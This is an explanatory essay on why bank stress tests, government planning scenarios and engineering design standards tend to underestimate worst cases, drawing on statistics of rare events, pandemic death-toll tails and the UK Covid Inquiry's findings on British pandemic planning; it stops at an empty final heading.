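# Why institutional worst-case scenarios are seldom bad enough

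## What stress tests, planning scenarios and design standards are

A worst-case scenario describes a severe event that an institution chooses to prepare for. Bank supervisors use such scenarios to decide how large a loss a bank must be able to absorb. Governments use them to decide which emergency plans and stockpiles to keep, and engineers use them to decide how strong a bridge or a power station has to be. In each field, preparations have sometimes fallen far short of what was needed, as in the banking crisis of 2008, the Covid-19 pandemic and the tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011.

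The people who set these worst cases mostly followed an orderly procedure with several stages, and a severe event can become a milder one at each stage. The procedure differs somewhat among banking, government and engineering.

### The bank stress test

A stress test is a calculation of how an institution would fare under a specified severe shock. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, specifies the shock for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. It then calculates the effect on each bank, using its own models and data that the banks supply. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England also run stress tests.

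For its 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve (2026) described a severe global recession in which US unemployment climbs to 10%, the economy shrinks by 4.6%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%. It calculated that 32 banks would together lose nearly $708 billion. A bank's survival depends on its capital, the shareholders' money that takes losses before depositors and other creditors do. The banks' main capital ratio, which measures capital against assets weighted by their riskiness, would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, compared with a legal minimum of 4.5%.

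Under a rule that the Federal Reserve (2020) adopted, the result sets the size of each bank's "stress capital buffer", a layer of capital held on top of the minimum requirement. This buffer had previously been a flat 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A poor result can hurt shareholders, because higher capital requirements can limit dividends and share buybacks (Sweet, 2026, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual*). In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to invite public comment every year on the scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026) gives 2028 as the first cycle with averaged buffers.

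If a real recession is deeper than the scenario, a bank uses up its buffer and then the capital beneath it. Many banks hold more capital than they must, so they may be able to absorb some further losses. After that, the bank defaults or the state steps in. *Macro stress tests and crises*, a 2009 article by Alfaro and Drehmann for the Bank for International Settlements, uses these two signs to date the start of a banking crisis.

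### The government planning scenario

British civil servants plan for what they call reasonable worst-case scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines one as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have set aside "highly unlikely extremes". In the current scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. The river flooding scenario is a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks.

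These scenarios are part of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is its public version, and the current edition has 95 risks. Each risk has an owner, usually a government department. According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials and experts agree on the scenario before the department enters the scenario's likelihood and impacts in a spreadsheet. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, departments score the impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and economic damage.

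A scenario also has to meet certain criteria to be included on the list. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, names two of them. The scenario had to reach a threshold of likelihood and represent the consequences of its type of risk well enough for others to plan from it. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that government departments and local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency planning in each area, then use the results to draw up response plans and build capabilities.

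A public body breaks no rule when an emergency is worse than its planning scenario. Responders carry on with the staff, stock and plans they have, and improvise the rest. Hallett found that the British government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy as soon as it faced Covid-19 in 2020. Governments also have no single figure, like a bank's capital ratio, that would show in advance how much spare capacity is left.

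### The engineering design basis

The design basis is the set of loads and accidents that a structure or plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, take the term from the nuclear industry, where it means the worst challenges from the environment that the system has to cope with. Regulators and standards committees usually set how severe or rare an event the designer must allow for. The designer then converts this into figures for the site, such as wave height, wind speed or strength of ground shaking, and those figures determine the height of the sea wall and the location of the backup generators.

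Engineers also set requirements for faults inside the system. Bloomfield and Rushby note that in civil aviation, no single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophic failure. The aim is defence in depth, which means having several safeguards so that the aircraft is not lost if one of them fails.

Engineers call anything worse than the design basis, or different in kind from it, a beyond-design-basis event. The designer makes no guarantee about how the structure will perform in such an event. It may have enough spare strength to survive, or it may fail outright, as happened at Fukushima when the tsunami came over the plant's defences. Raising a wall can also take years, whereas a bank can in principle sell new shares within weeks.

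### Five steps in common

The three tools differ in their legal force and in their mathematics, but the work runs in the same order.

| Step | Bank stress test | Planning scenario | Design basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a hazard | Global recession | Pandemic, flood, power cut | Flood, earthquake, failed component |
| Choose its size | Unemployment at 10%, share prices down 58% | Half the population ill | The 100-year flood |
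| Model the loss | Bad loans and trading losses | Deaths, disruption, economic damage | Water depth, strain on the structure |
| Compare the loss with capacity | Capital left, against the legal minimum | Hospital beds, staff, stockpiles | Strength of the wall, number of backups |
| Act on the result | Set the capital buffer | Write plans, buy equipment | Build higher, add safeguards |

In the second step, severity is the size of the shock that the scenario assumes. In the third, the loss model is the set of rules or equations that converts this shock into deaths, damage or money lost. The two are easy to confuse, but a severe scenario can still produce a small estimated loss if the model underestimates the effects of the shock. Severity is also hard to reduce to one number, because which of two tests is harsher for a bank can depend on what it owns. For example, the Federal Reserve's 2026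 test assumed a smaller fall in economic output than its 2025 test (4.6% rather than 7.8%) but a larger fall in share prices (58% rather than 50%).

A worst case can come out too mild at any of the five steps. Planners may choose the wrong hazard, or the right hazard at too small a size. A loss model may leave out how one failure causes another; few of the bank models that Alfaro and Drehmann surveyed included the damage that struggling banks do to the wider economy. Planners may also count on capacity that isn't available. Hallett found that British health and social care services were already running close to or beyond their limits in normal times, so they had little to spare for an emergency. Finally, the last step may not follow from the others. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 while it considered comments on its models, so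 the 2026 test changed no bank's requirement.

Modest errors at different steps compound. Suppose a true worst case would cause a loss of 100 units. If planners set the shock a fifth too low and the loss model understates the damage by a fifth, the forecast loss is 64. If a fifth of the capacity set aside to meet that loss proves unusable, about 51 units remain, roughly half of what the worst case requires.

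### Why the worst case has a limit

Stress tests, planning scenarios and design standards all limit how extreme an event to prepare for, and that limit falls short of the worst that could physically happen. Anything beyond it is left to luck, improvisation or some other safeguard, because protection costs money. A bank cannot pay out the capital it holds against losses; shortly after the 2026 results JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, raised its dividend and announced $50 billion of share buybacks. Doubling the height of one sea wall leaves less money for others. The Cabinet Office says it drops highly unlikely variations to keep planning "proportionate" and does not try to capture every risk. Hallett, who severely criticised British preparations, accepted that elected politicians have to weigh preparedness against competing demands on limited public money.

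An exceedance, an event larger than the chosen worst case, therefore does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Choosing a worst case milder than the worst possible event means accepting that events will occasionally exceed it. It is fairer to ask how often exceedances can be expected, which takes a little arithmetic to answer.

### Return periods

Engineers usually state the size of a rare event by its return period, the average time between events of at least that size. A 100-year flood is one that the river reaches or exceeds once a century on average, which means a 1% chance in any year. If the years are independent, the chance is still 1% in the year after such a flood, though the name misleads many people into thinking that a town which has just had one is safe for a long while.

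Over the life of a structure these small chances add up. Call the yearly chance *p*. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of meeting the event at least once is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Under the formula, a structure built for the 100-year event (*p* = 0.01) has about a 39% chance of meeting a worse one within 50 years (*n* = 50) and a 63% chance within 100 years. To reduce the 50-year chance to 10%, the designer would have to build for roughly the 475-year event.

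The same formula converts yearly odds into the odds used in the British risk register, where likelihood means the chance that a scenario happens at least once in five years (two years for malicious acts such as terrorism). Hallett quotes a briefing for the health secretary who took office in 2018, which put the chance of pandemic influenza at 3% a year because there were three such pandemics in the 20th century. That is about 14% over five years, which is consistent with the 2026 register's likelihood of between 5% and 25% for a future pandemic. The least likely scenarios on the register's scale have less than a 0.2% chance in five years, or a return period of more than about 2,500 years.

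The number of sites matters as much as the number of years. If a country has a thousand structures in places with unrelated weather, each built for the 100-year event, about ten of them should face a worse event every year. News reports of a "once in a century" flood almost every month would therefore not mean that the engineers had made mistakes.

### Two ways for a worst case to fail

The first fault is that larger events come more often than the stated odds allow. Detecting it requires counting events, because a single disaster at a single site is weak evidence either way. If a structure's 100-year standard is correct, the chance of it being exceeded two or more times in 50 years is about 9%, which could easily be bad luck. The chance of three or more is about 1.4%, so if that happens, the more likely explanation is that the standard underestimated how often such events occur.

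Counting also requires stated odds. Engineers commonly state them, and the British register gives a range. The Federal Reserve (2026) says only that its scenarios are hypothetical and not forecasts, and it attaches no return period to them. The usual standard for a bank scenario, "severe yet plausible", includes no number. A bank test can therefore be too mild for years without any record that would prove it.

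The second fault is that the event takes a form nobody planned for, which can happen even when the scenario is severe. The British pandemic scenario of 2019 assumed 820,000 deaths from influenza, but the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus. Alfaro and Drehmann observe that in the financial crisis, the damage in many countries came from large shocks to foreign assets, while most stress tests examined the domestic economy. Aviation has the clearest record of this fault. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that the system met its safety requirements; the failures all trace back to the requirements or to the hazard analysis behind them. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, its designers had not dealt properly with the possibility that one faulty sensor could make an automatic flight-control system act wrongly.

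Using larger numbers in a scenario corrects the first fault but may do nothing about the second, because an influenza plan that assumes twice as many deaths is still a plan only for influenza. The British government tries to address the second fault by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of power or a surge of patients. This helps to the extent that a new emergency has similar effects to earlier ones.

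## Why worst cases taken from past data come out too mild

Planners usually start from the worst shocks on record when deciding how large a shock to prepare for. Alfaro and Drehmann write that bank stress testers commonly either replay a past crisis or take a large multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures vary around their average. In an assessment of Britain's financial system by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the shocks were about three standard deviations from the average. Even testers who invent a scenario tend to judge whether it is plausible by comparing it with what has already happened. Relying on the past works badly if the record is short or unusually calm.

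### The calm decade before 2007

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, addressed this problem during the banking crisis in a speech called *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009). He compared the British economy from 1998 to 2007, which he called the "Golden Decade", with records going back to 1857. The decade had been extraordinarily steady.

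| Yearly figure | Standard deviation, 1998–2007 (percentage points) | Standard deviation since 1857 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Earnings growth | 0.5 | 6.4 |

The choice of period made a large difference to the worst case. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, required banks to simulate the kind of shock that comes once in 25 years. A bank that looked back over 25 years in 2007 would have found that the economy shrank by 1.4% at worst. Since 1857, the average 1-in-25-year result was a fall of 3.8%, so a bank relying on the recent record would have tested itself against a recession little more than a third as deep.

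By a rough calculation, the milder recession was an ordinary event. If growth follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the long-run average of 2.0% and standard deviation of 2.7 points, a fall of 1.4% or more happens about one year in ten.

The mistake was harder to spot with share prices. The Golden Decade lacked the extreme months, but its standard deviation of monthly price changes was 4.1%, the same as over the three centuries of data, so it would have looked typical to anyone who checked only the usual ups and downs. Haldane calculated that if the decade's distribution had been the true one, the three worst months in the history of the British market would have been 12.7, 6.9 and 6.5 standard deviations from the average. Two of them came in 1720, when the South Sea bubble burst, and the third was October 1987. For comparison, under a normal distribution a daily loss of 7.26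 standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, the American investment bank, spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row, and Haldane's explanation was that the model was wrong.

Haldane considered a firm that sold insurance against British share prices falling by more than half, and set its price using data from the Golden Decade. The firm would have charged nearly 90% too little. He partly blamed disaster myopia, the habit of discounting rare events that happened long ago, but an analyst without that habit would have reached the same price from the same ten years of data.

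### A test on 43 banking crises

Britain's decade might have been an unlucky exception. Alfaro and Drehmann used 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974 to check whether past data would have given a severe enough scenario elsewhere.

For each crisis, they built a simple model in which economic growth depends only on its own recent past and on random shocks. They fitted it to that country's data up to the crisis, so that it contained only what policymakers could have known. They then found the time when growth had fallen furthest below the model's forecast, whether or not a banking crisis was the cause. They applied this shortfall to the model as the stress a year before the crisis began, and compared the resulting drop in growth with the real one, measured from a year before the crisis to the lowest point in the two years after it.

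| Crises | Number | Stress milder than the real event |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Began before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| Followed high growth (over 2% a year for three years) | 29 | 83% |
| Followed low growth | 14 | 36% |

Having one crisis in the data was not enough to anticipate the size of the next. Several of the 11 countries hit in 2007 and 2008 had been through banking crises before. The data for the American model, for example, included the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s.

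The gap between high and low growth is awkward for supervisors, because banks can raise capital most easily during a boom. Some of the gap may arise because Alfaro and Drehmann measured the drop from the growth rate before the crisis, and growth has further to fall when the economy is booming.

The model, like most at the time, leaves out the damage that failing banks do to the economy. Including it would have made the stress harsher. The model also leaves out government rescues, without which the actual falls might have been deeper. The starting date of a crisis is often debatable. And in 28 of the 43 cases, the statistical relationship in the model broke down around the time of the crisis, so a larger shock in the same equations might not have given a realistic answer either.

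The percentages have two further limits. The sample includes only crises, so it shows how well a stress scenario based on past data covers a crisis when one occurs, but not how often growth falls below the stressed level in general. The 11 recent cases were also part of one worldwide crisis, so they are closer to a single large failure than to 11 separate ones.

Official stress tests before the crisis did no better. More than a third of the 30 countries published results in IMF assessments between 2005 and the middle of 2007. According to Alfaro and Drehmann, the overwhelming majority of these tests indicated that the country's banks were robust even in very severe scenarios. The IMF had carefully pointed out the models' weaknesses, and some of these countries did escape a full banking crisis. Even so, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office later named stress tests as a source of complacency,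 because they could not capture the dangers of new and complex financial products.

In August 2008 the IMF's *Iceland* (2008) cautioned that Icelandic banks' capital might not be an adequate buffer, and that the banks had come to depend more on central banks for ready cash. But the Central Bank of Iceland reported that the four largest banks all passed the national supervisor's stress test. The test used figures for the middle of that year and combined losses on shares, bonds, loans and the currency. In early October the three big commercial banks failed. They made up nearly nine-tenths of the banking system, according to the central bank's *Financial Stability* report.

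A tester who wanted a harsher scenario would have struggled to defend it. Before August 2007, the interest rate banks charged one another for three-month loans had stayed 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points above the expected overnight rate. Alfaro and Drehmann write that a test assuming a gap of more than 3 points would certainly have been rejected as implausible. The gap widened dramatically during the crisis.

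### How far back to look

Haldane's comparison depends on a longer record, which seems the obvious remedy. Alfaro and Drehmann object that using one ignores structural change. They doubt that an economy could have stayed the same since the United States was a colony, and note that information technology may have changed how banks affect one another much more recently.

They are right that the long record cannot give exact odds. The British data since 1857 cover two world wars and several monetary systems, so the long-run figure does not prove that Britain in 2007 had a 4% chance each year of a 3.8% fall in output. But the same objection applies to 25 years of data. In 2007 banks were exposed to structured investment vehicles and other new products whose dangers nobody could have learned from the record of the 1980s. Structural change also does not always make the world safer.

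The long record is more useful as a check. If output has fallen by 3.8% about once every 25 years for a century and a half, a bank that wants to test itself against a milder recession should be able to explain what now prevents a 3.8% fall.

### How soon a record falls

Even if nothing in the world changes, the worst event on record is a weak limit. Suppose that each year's largest event comes from the same distribution, independently of other years. Take the last *n* years and the next *m* years together. The largest event of the whole period is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + *m* years, so the chance that it falls in the future, and beats the existing record, is

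*m* / (*n* + *m*)

This holds for floods, share prices and epidemics, because the argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. There is a 1-in-26 chance that next year will be worse than any of the previous 25, which is close to the standard the British regulator asked for. The chance that at least one of the next 25 years will be worse is 50%. If engineers build a bridge to last 100 years and design it for the worst flood of the previous 50, it has a two-in-three chance of meeting a larger one.

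These odds are averages over all possible histories, calm and stormy. After a calm stretch, a new record is more likely than the formula gives, though nothing in the recent data would show it. On the rough calculation above, a fall larger than the British record of 1.4% was due about every ten years rather than every 26. Records also break sooner when a hazard is growing, as with flooding in a warming climate.

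### Errors in estimating rare events

Engineers and statisticians often fit a curve to past data and extend it to events rarer than any on record, such as the 1-in-1,000-year loss. This adds another error, which makes the estimate too mild on average even when the method looks neutral.

The simplest example is an exponential distribution, in which each extra unit of loss makes an event rarer by the same factor. If the true average loss is *μ*, the chance of a loss above *x* is *e*^(−*x*/*μ*), so the 1-in-100 level is *μ* × ln 100, or about 4.6 times the average. A planner does not know *μ* and uses the average of the observed losses instead. In this example, the planner has ten observations, the losses really are exponential and conditions are stable.

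The estimate of the average is as likely to be somewhat too high as too low, give or take a little, but the consequences are lopsided. If it is 30% too low, the supposed 1-in-100 level has a true chance of 4.0%. If it is 30% too high, the true chance is 0.25%. The mean of those two figures is 2.1%, more than double the intended 1%. Averaging over every sample of ten that the planner might have drawn gives

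(1 + (ln 100)/10)^−10 ≈ 0.023

or about 1 in 44. For the level set as 1-in-1,000, ln 1,000 replaces ln 100, and the result is about 1 in 190. More data help, though slowly at the rarer level.

| Number of observations | True average odds of the "1-in-100" level | True average odds of the "1-in-1,000" level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 190 |
| 30 | 1 in 73 | 1 in 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 800 |

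If many banks each set their own limit from ten years of independent data, their regulator would therefore see more than twice as many breaches as the stated standard implies, even though no bank had cheated or chosen a mild scenario on purpose.

In this example the planner could correct for the error by setting the level at 5.85 times the estimated average instead of 4.61 times. This brings the average odds back to 1 in 100 but means preparing for a loss 27% larger. Real planners rarely know the shape of the distribution, though, and choosing the wrong shape can matter far more than having too little data.

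### How much worse the next event can be

The shape of the distribution matters most in the tail, the rare and extreme end of the range of outcomes. In a normal distribution, outcomes become rarer very quickly as they get more extreme. An outcome more than 6 standard deviations above the mean is over a million times rarer than one more than 3 above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that the next record can far exceed the last.

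The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Above some threshold *u*, the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is (*u*/*x*)^*α*, and a smaller *α* means a heavier tail. With *α* = 1.5, doubling the size makes an event only about 2.8 times rarer.

Suppose a planner prepares for events up to *u*, and a larger one arrives. When *α* is above 1, its average size is

*αu* / (*α* − 1)

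Under a power law with *α* = 1.5, outcomes above a threshold *u* average 3*u*. If a health ministry plans for 100,000 deaths, the epidemics that exceed the plan kill 300,000 people on average. Half of them kill fewer than about 159,000, but a few enormous ones pull up the average. Under a normal distribution, outcomes beyond 3 standard deviations average only about 3.3 standard deviations.

Raising the limit does not solve the problem either. If the ministry doubles its plan to 200,000 deaths, fewer epidemics will exceed it, but those that do will average 600,000 deaths. A planner used to normal distributions would expect events to exceed the plan only slightly, and might reasonably count on spare beds or extra structural strength to cover the difference. With a heavy tail, a margin of 10% or 20% covers only a minority of the events that exceed the plan.

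### The tail of pandemic deaths

Epidemic death tolls may have a tail like this. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists death tolls for 72 epidemics that killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The median toll was 76,000, while the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths, accounts for about two-fifths of the total. Without it, the mean would be about 3 million.

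They then estimated the tail from the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, roughly a third of the list. Their result corresponds to an *α* of about 0.62. When *α* is below 1, the formula for the average size no longer works because the average is infinite. The mean of the recorded epidemics therefore never settles, and keeps jumping upwards as new extremes arrive.

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll must be finite. To account for this limit, Cirillo and Taleb rescaled the death tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, estimated the tail on that scale, and converted the result back. For epidemics above the threshold, they estimated an average of 20.1 million deaths, while the historical figures average 13.9 million. They concluded that planners should study the extremes directly rather than base precautions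 on an epidemic model's average forecast.

Old death tolls are often little better than guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb repeated the estimate 10,000 times with every toll changed at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times with up to seven epidemics removed. The tail stayed very heavy throughout. But the estimate is still imprecise. They put 1/*α*, which measures how heavy the tail is, at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, and they accept that more data might show the average to be finite.

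Corral (2020) reanalysed the same list in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fitted the data at least as well as a Pareto distribution. A log-normal tail eventually thins faster than a Pareto tail. For the 21 largest epidemics a statistical test did favour the Pareto form, but Corral got the same result from artificial data drawn from a log-normal. The estimate of *α*, which should stay steady for a true Pareto tail, also kept rising as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds.

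The list itself has large gaps. The only epidemic it lists between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485 is the Black Death, but it lists 11 since 2008. Corral easily found ten missing epidemics in Spain alone that each killed over 10,000 people. Removing entries at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, cannot show what difference the missing epidemics would make.

Corral's criticism weakens the claim about the exact form of the tail much more than it weakens the case for caution. He asked how many people an epidemic should be expected to kill in total once it has killed a million. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached that size averaged about 21 million deaths. His log-normal distribution gave about 109 million, which he thought exaggerated. A planner who accepted that distribution would still have to expect some epidemics many times worse than any ordinary plan assumes.

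A later study with more data, *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), covered 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and measured each by its deaths per year as a share of world population. It found a heavy tail with an exponent of 0.71, not far from Cirillo and Taleb's figure, but it used the same family of curves and so did not settle Corral's objection. The researchers estimate that a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now has a return period of nearly 880 years, and one as intense as Covid-19 a return period of 129 years.

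Those figures correct the return periods that Marani and colleagues first published, which were 400 and 59 years. The page for their data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), attributes the revision to an error in the computer code. The error had made severe pandemics look more than twice as frequent as the method implied, so estimates from past data can also come out too harsh.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues relied less on the historical record in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023). They simulated the global spread of influenza, coronaviruses and some other viruses to produce 100,000 possible versions of the coming year. Respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people per simulated year, with few or no deaths in many years and enormous numbers in others. The researchers regard this estimate as a lower bound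 because they left out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and pathogens unknown to science.

A short record can make the tail of a distribution look lighter than it is. Madhav and colleagues fitted a curve to outbreaks of dangerous animal-borne diseases between 1970 and 1995, then refitted it with the data extended to 2010 and to 2020. The tail grew longer and heavier each time. They suspect this happened both because the larger samples included rarer events and because outbreaks were getting worse.

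Their simulations put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at 2–3% a year, or one every 33 to 50 years on average. Marani and colleagues estimate one every 129 years. The estimates differ partly because one team counted total deaths and the other counted deaths per year relative to population. Over five years, the chance is about 10–14% by the first estimate and 4% by the second, and only the first falls within the British risk register's range of 5% to 25%.

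## How one plausible scenario narrowed British pandemic planning

In 2019 British planners were preparing for a pandemic that would kill 820,000 people. Covid-19 killed somewhat more than 200,000 in Britain, although lockdowns and vaccines held down that toll, while the planning figure assumed no countermeasures. Britain's lack of preparation came from planning for one form of pandemic rather than from expecting too few deaths. The planners' assumptions about that form left little reason to prepare the measures that the country ended up using.

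### How a risk entered the national assessment

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, compiled the government's risk assessments. According to Hallett, its 2014 and 2016 editions left out any risk with less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019 the cut-off was a 1-in-100,000 chance over one to two years. Both cut-offs correspond to an event expected at most once in 100,000 years. Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as Covid-19 comes about once in 129 years, so the likelihood threshold did not exclude it.

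The next stage narrowed the planning. The secretariat grouped similar risks and chose one reasonable worst-case scenario to represent each group, which made it easier to compare a flood with a terrorist attack. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that the 2019 edition covered more than 130 risks, so there was a practical reason to keep each entry short. Officials described the scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. But the planning figures had proved far too high in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response, had already reported unease that people would read the scenarios as predictions.

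Infectious diseases in humans had two scenarios, one for pandemic influenza and one for any other emerging infection.

| Edition | Pandemic influenza: deaths | Pandemic influenza: people ill | Other emerging infection: deaths | Other emerging infection: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
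| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 British officials had one scenario for pandemic influenza and another for new viruses other than influenza. The influenza scenario was 4,100 times as deadly, and there was no scenario in between. The other described an outbreak that a few specialist hospital units would handle. Officials assumed that the influenza scenario represented every kind of pandemic well enough for planning.

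Hallett identified five flaws in this approach. Planners relied on a single scenario, gave little thought to preventing the disease from spreading, overlooked how one emergency can set off others, neglected long-term weaknesses such as poor health, and did not connect the assessment to what the country could do.

### An outbreak modelled on SARS

The figure of 200 deaths came from one episode, the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2002 and 2003. This coronavirus disease killed about a tenth of the people known to have caught it but died out before it became a pandemic.

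In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the health department, described a new outbreak as "likely" and "probable" but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department nevertheless based its scenario on SARS alone, which Hallett calls a significant error. A single past outbreak is a very weak limit on how bad the next could be because, as with flood records, if planners know of only one comparable event, there is a 50% chance that the next will be worse.

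The 2019 scenario also assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. This kept the imagined outbreak small, so nobody had a reason to build a tracing system that could handle hundreds of thousands of cases. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures, and neither scenario led planners to ask what it would take to control a large outbreak.

Officials were less prepared than they believed even for the small scenario. Successive risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for the plan, the government did not produce it, and she was not satisfied that it had ever existed. She received only interim plans from two public health agencies. One dated from December 2003, and the other was an internal document about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease.

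### Treating the spread as inevitable

Britain's only pandemic strategy was the health department's 2011 influenza strategy. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 67 million, that means up to 837,500 deaths. The department thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either in its country of origin or on arrival in Britain. It also thought planners could not count on local restrictions even to gain time.

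The strategy was therefore for services to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three, while healthy people carried on with their normal lives as far as possible. Hallett points out that when ministers and officials called Britain well prepared, they meant that it could manage this number of deaths, not that it could prevent them.

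Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told her that Britain had "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" instead of one for preventing it. He considered this a much bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. Hancock had an interest in blaming an inherited doctrine, since he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. In his view, officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but were right to have a plan for when everything else failed.

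There are good reasons to calculate a worst case without countermeasures. Officials explained that they left countermeasures out of the 2019 scenario because the effect of any countermeasure would depend on the virus. An unmitigated death toll also shows how much a successful defence would be worth. British planners mostly used it to work out how many sick and dying people the services would have to manage. Their pessimism about stopping the spread was easier to defend for influenza than for slower viruses. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next within a few days, which leaves contact tracers little time. But because the planners had only one pandemic scenario, they applied the same pessimism to every virus.

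In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, that departments used the risk assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but only "variably" to decide on prevention. He repeated the point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound like a broken record. In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment called support for prevention "admirable" but worried that it could make the document less agile.

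### The damage done by the response

On 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home. Nobody had assessed the effects of such an order in advance, because the planning scenario did not include one. In April 2022 a new government board on pandemic preparedness noted that the economy had shrunk by 25% between February and April 2020, the largest fall on record, partly because of lockdown. The board called the missing assessment a significant gap.

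Hallett cites an estimate that government spending because of Covid-19 will exceed £376 billion. The top band for economic damage on the 2020 public risk register's impact scale began at £10 billion. A pandemic already had the highest impact score, so adding the cost of a lockdown would not have raised it. Such a scale can rank risks, but it gives a finance ministry little idea of what it might have to pay.

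George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for a whole population staying at home for months. He said nobody had thought such a policy possible until China adopted it. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, argued that her department lacked the resources to plan in detail for every contingency. Hallett accepted that a rigid plan would have been of limited use, but she thought the Treasury could still have worked with health officials to identify the main economic options for a range of pandemics.

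Officials knew about the wider weakness before Covid-19. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, who had succeeded Walport, wrote to Katharine Hammond, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. He warned that the assessment did not adequately capture how one risk could amplify another. Hammond agreed that this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began about six months later.

### Poor health and missing capacity

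The same virus does more damage in a population that is already ill, but the loss model behind the British scenario barely accounted for this. The full influenza assessment of 2019 had only a short section on vulnerable groups. Most emergency plans did not define vulnerable people, and those that did usually counted only people with certain medical conditions. Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, the Inquiry's expert witnesses on health inequality, said Britain entered the pandemic with depleted public services and worsening health among the poorest people.

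The assessments for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not fill the gap. Scottish officials largely replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones, and Wales had no national risk register of its own. Hallett concluded that separate assessments would have shown how the response needed to differ between populations.

Planners also failed to match the scenario with the equipment and skills that different pandemics would require. Officials thought the influenza strategy could be adapted to other respiratory diseases, an idea known as "ready for flu, ready for anything". NHS England ran a separate programme for dangerous infections that affected small numbers of people, and it routinely used testing, tracing and isolation. Hallett found no good explanation for keeping the two separate. She argues that if officials had considered them together, they could have prepared to expand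 those measures for a pandemic.

She recommends that planners first identify the risk and build what they need to deal with it. They should then recalculate the risk based on what the country actually has, because a country that can trace contacts on a large scale will lose fewer people to the same virus. Without the second calculation, a government can keep believing its plan is adequate. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports Hallett's later finding that all four UK governments reacted too slowly in early 2020, partly because they relied on misleading assurances that the country was prepared.

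### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

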